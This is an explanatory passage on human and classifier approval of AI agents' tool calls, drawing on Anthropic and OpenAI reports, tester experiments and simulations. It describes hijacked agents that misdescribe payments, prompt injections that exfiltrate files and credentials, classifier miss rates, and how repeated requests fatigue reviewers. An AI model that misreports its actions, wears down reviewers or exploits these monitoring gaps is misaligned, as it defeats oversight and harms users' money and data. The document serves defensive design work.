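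The software that holds a call for approval should build the screen the approver sees from the call's own arguments and from records the agent can't edit, not from the agent's summary. Text that makes an agent propose a harmful call can also make it describe the call as harmless. For example, a hijacked agent might report that it is paying the usual supplier while the call contains another account number. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* applies the same reasoning to a classifier that approves calls for the company's coding agent. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

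A human approver also can't rule out an attack by checking that the work is going well, because an attack such as AutoInject, by Chen and colleagues, can let the agent finish the user's task.

Showing a reviewer an action's exact arguments doesn't help if the reviewer can't interpret them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Code could rely on approval prompts at first because most of its users are developers who can read shell commands. The company didn't expect the office workers who use Claude Cowork to be able to do this, so it confined Cowork's code to a virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user selects. Payments are easier to review than shell commands because a clerk understands an amount and an account number. The software could show the new account number beside the one on file, along with the email that supplied the new number.

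Human approval also has to come before anything runs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in Claude Code that took effect before the user had consented to anything. In one, a downloaded project could run an attacker's command before Claude Code asked the user whether to trust the project's folder.

### When the agent decides whether to ask

OpenAI trained its browsing agents to ask for confirmation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked before 91.0% of the actions that called for it, which the company considers an underestimate. In the tests, it asked before every financial transaction, every change to sharing permissions, and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. When the agent was using its visual browser in an email or bank account, a feature called Watch Mode paused it if the user became inactive or left the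 conversation.

These figures measure how often the agent asks for approval, but not how well people answer. They also come from tests of the agent's own mistakes, not of attacks. In a separate test in the same document, the agent resisted only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch private data and send it out through the visual browser. OpenAI doesn't report whether the agent asked the user before obeying the rest. An operator who assumes the model is compromised has to expect that the agent won't ask, and must have other software hold the call.

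### How people answer

Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reader would accept them too, and the high rates don't prove that people have stopped reading. Users do reject 39% of Claude's plans, though probably more often because they want a different design than because they see a danger.

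An experiment in the same publication provides better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

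The approval prompt displayed the dangerous command accurately, but that wasn't enough of a safeguard. However, the testers were in a test environment and risked nothing of their own. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval with its own classifier. A finance manager approving a payment from the firm's account might read more carefully, but the study can't show how much more.

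Many users also switch the prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. According to Anthropic, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users. They also interrupt the agent more often while it works, but an interruption may come too late to stop an immediate payment.

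### Asking less often

A sandbox lets the agent work freely within fixed limits and prompts the user only when the agent tries to go beyond them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's own use of Claude Code. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises developers who use Codex to adjust the sandbox to cover those actions, using narrow rules. A broad rule, such as one that allows every command beginning with "python", could remove the protection altogether.

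Users can't refuse an action that the sandbox permits without their approval. Cowork's sandbox, for example, had to allow connections to Anthropic's servers because the product can't work without them. An outside party showed Anthropic that a file with hidden instructions could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because it went to an approved address. Anthropic now blocks requests to its servers unless they carry the session's credentials. Fewer approval prompts may therefore mean that the limits are better placed, or that users no longer get to review a disclosure that can't be undone.

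### Letting a classifier approve

Anthropic and OpenAI now also offer a second model as the approver. In Anthropic's auto mode, a quick filter checks each call that the fixed rules don't allow, and any call it flags gets a slower check with written reasoning. OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, Auto-review, keeps the same sandbox and changes only who reviews a request to leave it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that sessions with Auto-review stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

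In the study with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 that it missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. This probably understates what a person could add in practice, because someone who saw only a few requests might read them more closely, though the study didn't test this.

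Anthropic reports that the classifier did somewhat worse on mistakes Claude had made in real work. It missed 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, while blocking only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

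The classifier also never reads tool observations, which keeps planted instructions away from it but prevents it from tracing where an argument came from. In the data-flow attack, it would see that the clerk had asked to pay the supplier and that the agent was paying someone the right amount, so it might well approve.

Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against both companies' agents. The attacks aimed at irreversible harm, such as fraud or data theft.

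| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded, no approval checks | Attacks that succeeded, automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (average of the latest models) | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode adds. Auto-review blocked roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Sol, but 42 of the 720 attacks still succeeded. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version, and that the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension.

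A hijacked agent can also try again after a refusal. Auto mode allows retries so that an agent that hasn't been hijacked can find a safer approach, but it hands over to a person after three blocked calls in a row or 20 in a session. If each harmful call had the study's 11% chance of getting past the classifier and the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 30% of the time in three attempts and about 90% of the time in 20. The real chances are probably lower, since a classifier that blocks one deletion will tend to block a similar one. If no user is present when the limit is reached, Anthropic's software ends the run, which is safer for an irreversible call.

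### A simulated agent that keeps asking

Repeated requests also wear down human reviewers, and Aljumaily and colleagues simulated how far this could go. Their imaginary agent is fully compromised and proposes every harmful call it can, in every variant. A simulated reviewer sees calls that score at least 8 out of 10 for severity, and any call that scores at least 3 once the agent has read untrusted text. The reviewer catches a harmful call with probability

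`h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93^k`

Here `L`, the average number of requests in a harmless task, represents fatigue, and `k` is the number of earlier attempts and requests by the attacker. When `k` reaches ten, the reviewer is about half as likely to catch a harmful call as at the start.

With this reviewer and taint tracking but no monitor, the agent obtained a severe action in every run. Fatigue wasn't the main cause, since the agent still obtained one in 92.6% of runs without fatigue or the effect of repeated requests. Even a tireless reviewer who catches 90% of harmful calls will let at least one through in a set of 25 about 93% of the time.

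A cap on requests made a large difference. Once the cap is reached, the software refuses every further request without asking anyone. The table shows results for caps of different sizes.

| Requests allowed per run | Runs with a severe action | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 99.5% |

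This simulation assumes, probably generously, that the reviewer has a 90% chance of catching a harmful call before any allowance for fatigue. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6%. If real reviewers did that badly, a cap of one request would still let through most attacks that used that request. A cap can also block honest work, because a hijacked agent could use up the only request before the clerk's genuine payment came up.

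The strictest monitor stops every severe action by itself, so asking the reviewer only about severe calls added nothing. Asking about milder calls after the agent had read untrusted text cut the share of runs with any unauthorised action from 23.1% to 8.7%, and required about 0.6 requests per harmless task. Aljumaily and colleagues therefore suggest using people to judge what fixed rules can't, such as whether a permitted report is true.

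### Approval for a few irreversible calls

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that users confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that prompts people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". Defenders of approval reply that this happens when software asks about everything. They would require approval only for a few irreversible calls, have trusted software display them, and limit how many of these calls an agent can request.

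At the accounts firm, payments that match both an invoice and the supplier register would go through without approval. The software would stop only a payment to an unlisted account, and show the finance manager the amount, both account numbers and the email that supplied the new one. If the manager refused, the software would hold back that payment while the assistant carried on with the other invoices. The manager might see one such request a week and would have a definite task, ringing the supplier.

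The experiment with the testers partly supports this reply, because they caught more dangerous commands when they had seen fewer prompts. But even early in a session they missed about five in six, so asking for approval less often is unlikely to be enough alone. The rest of the improvement would have to come from a clearer screen and a reviewer who is responsible for the money, and none of these studies measured the effect of either. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

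The company designed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This prevents a hurried click from releasing the data, but only if the classifier recognises the disclosure.

Approval also fails if the attacker has deceived the approver. In a security exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee an ordinary-looking request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. One of the prompt's setup steps was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. Someone who has just pasted in a colleague's instructions has little reason to question a step that follows from them. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the files the agent can read and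 the places it can send data would work in such a case. For payments, the accounts firm could at least require approval from someone other than the person who gave the assistant the email.
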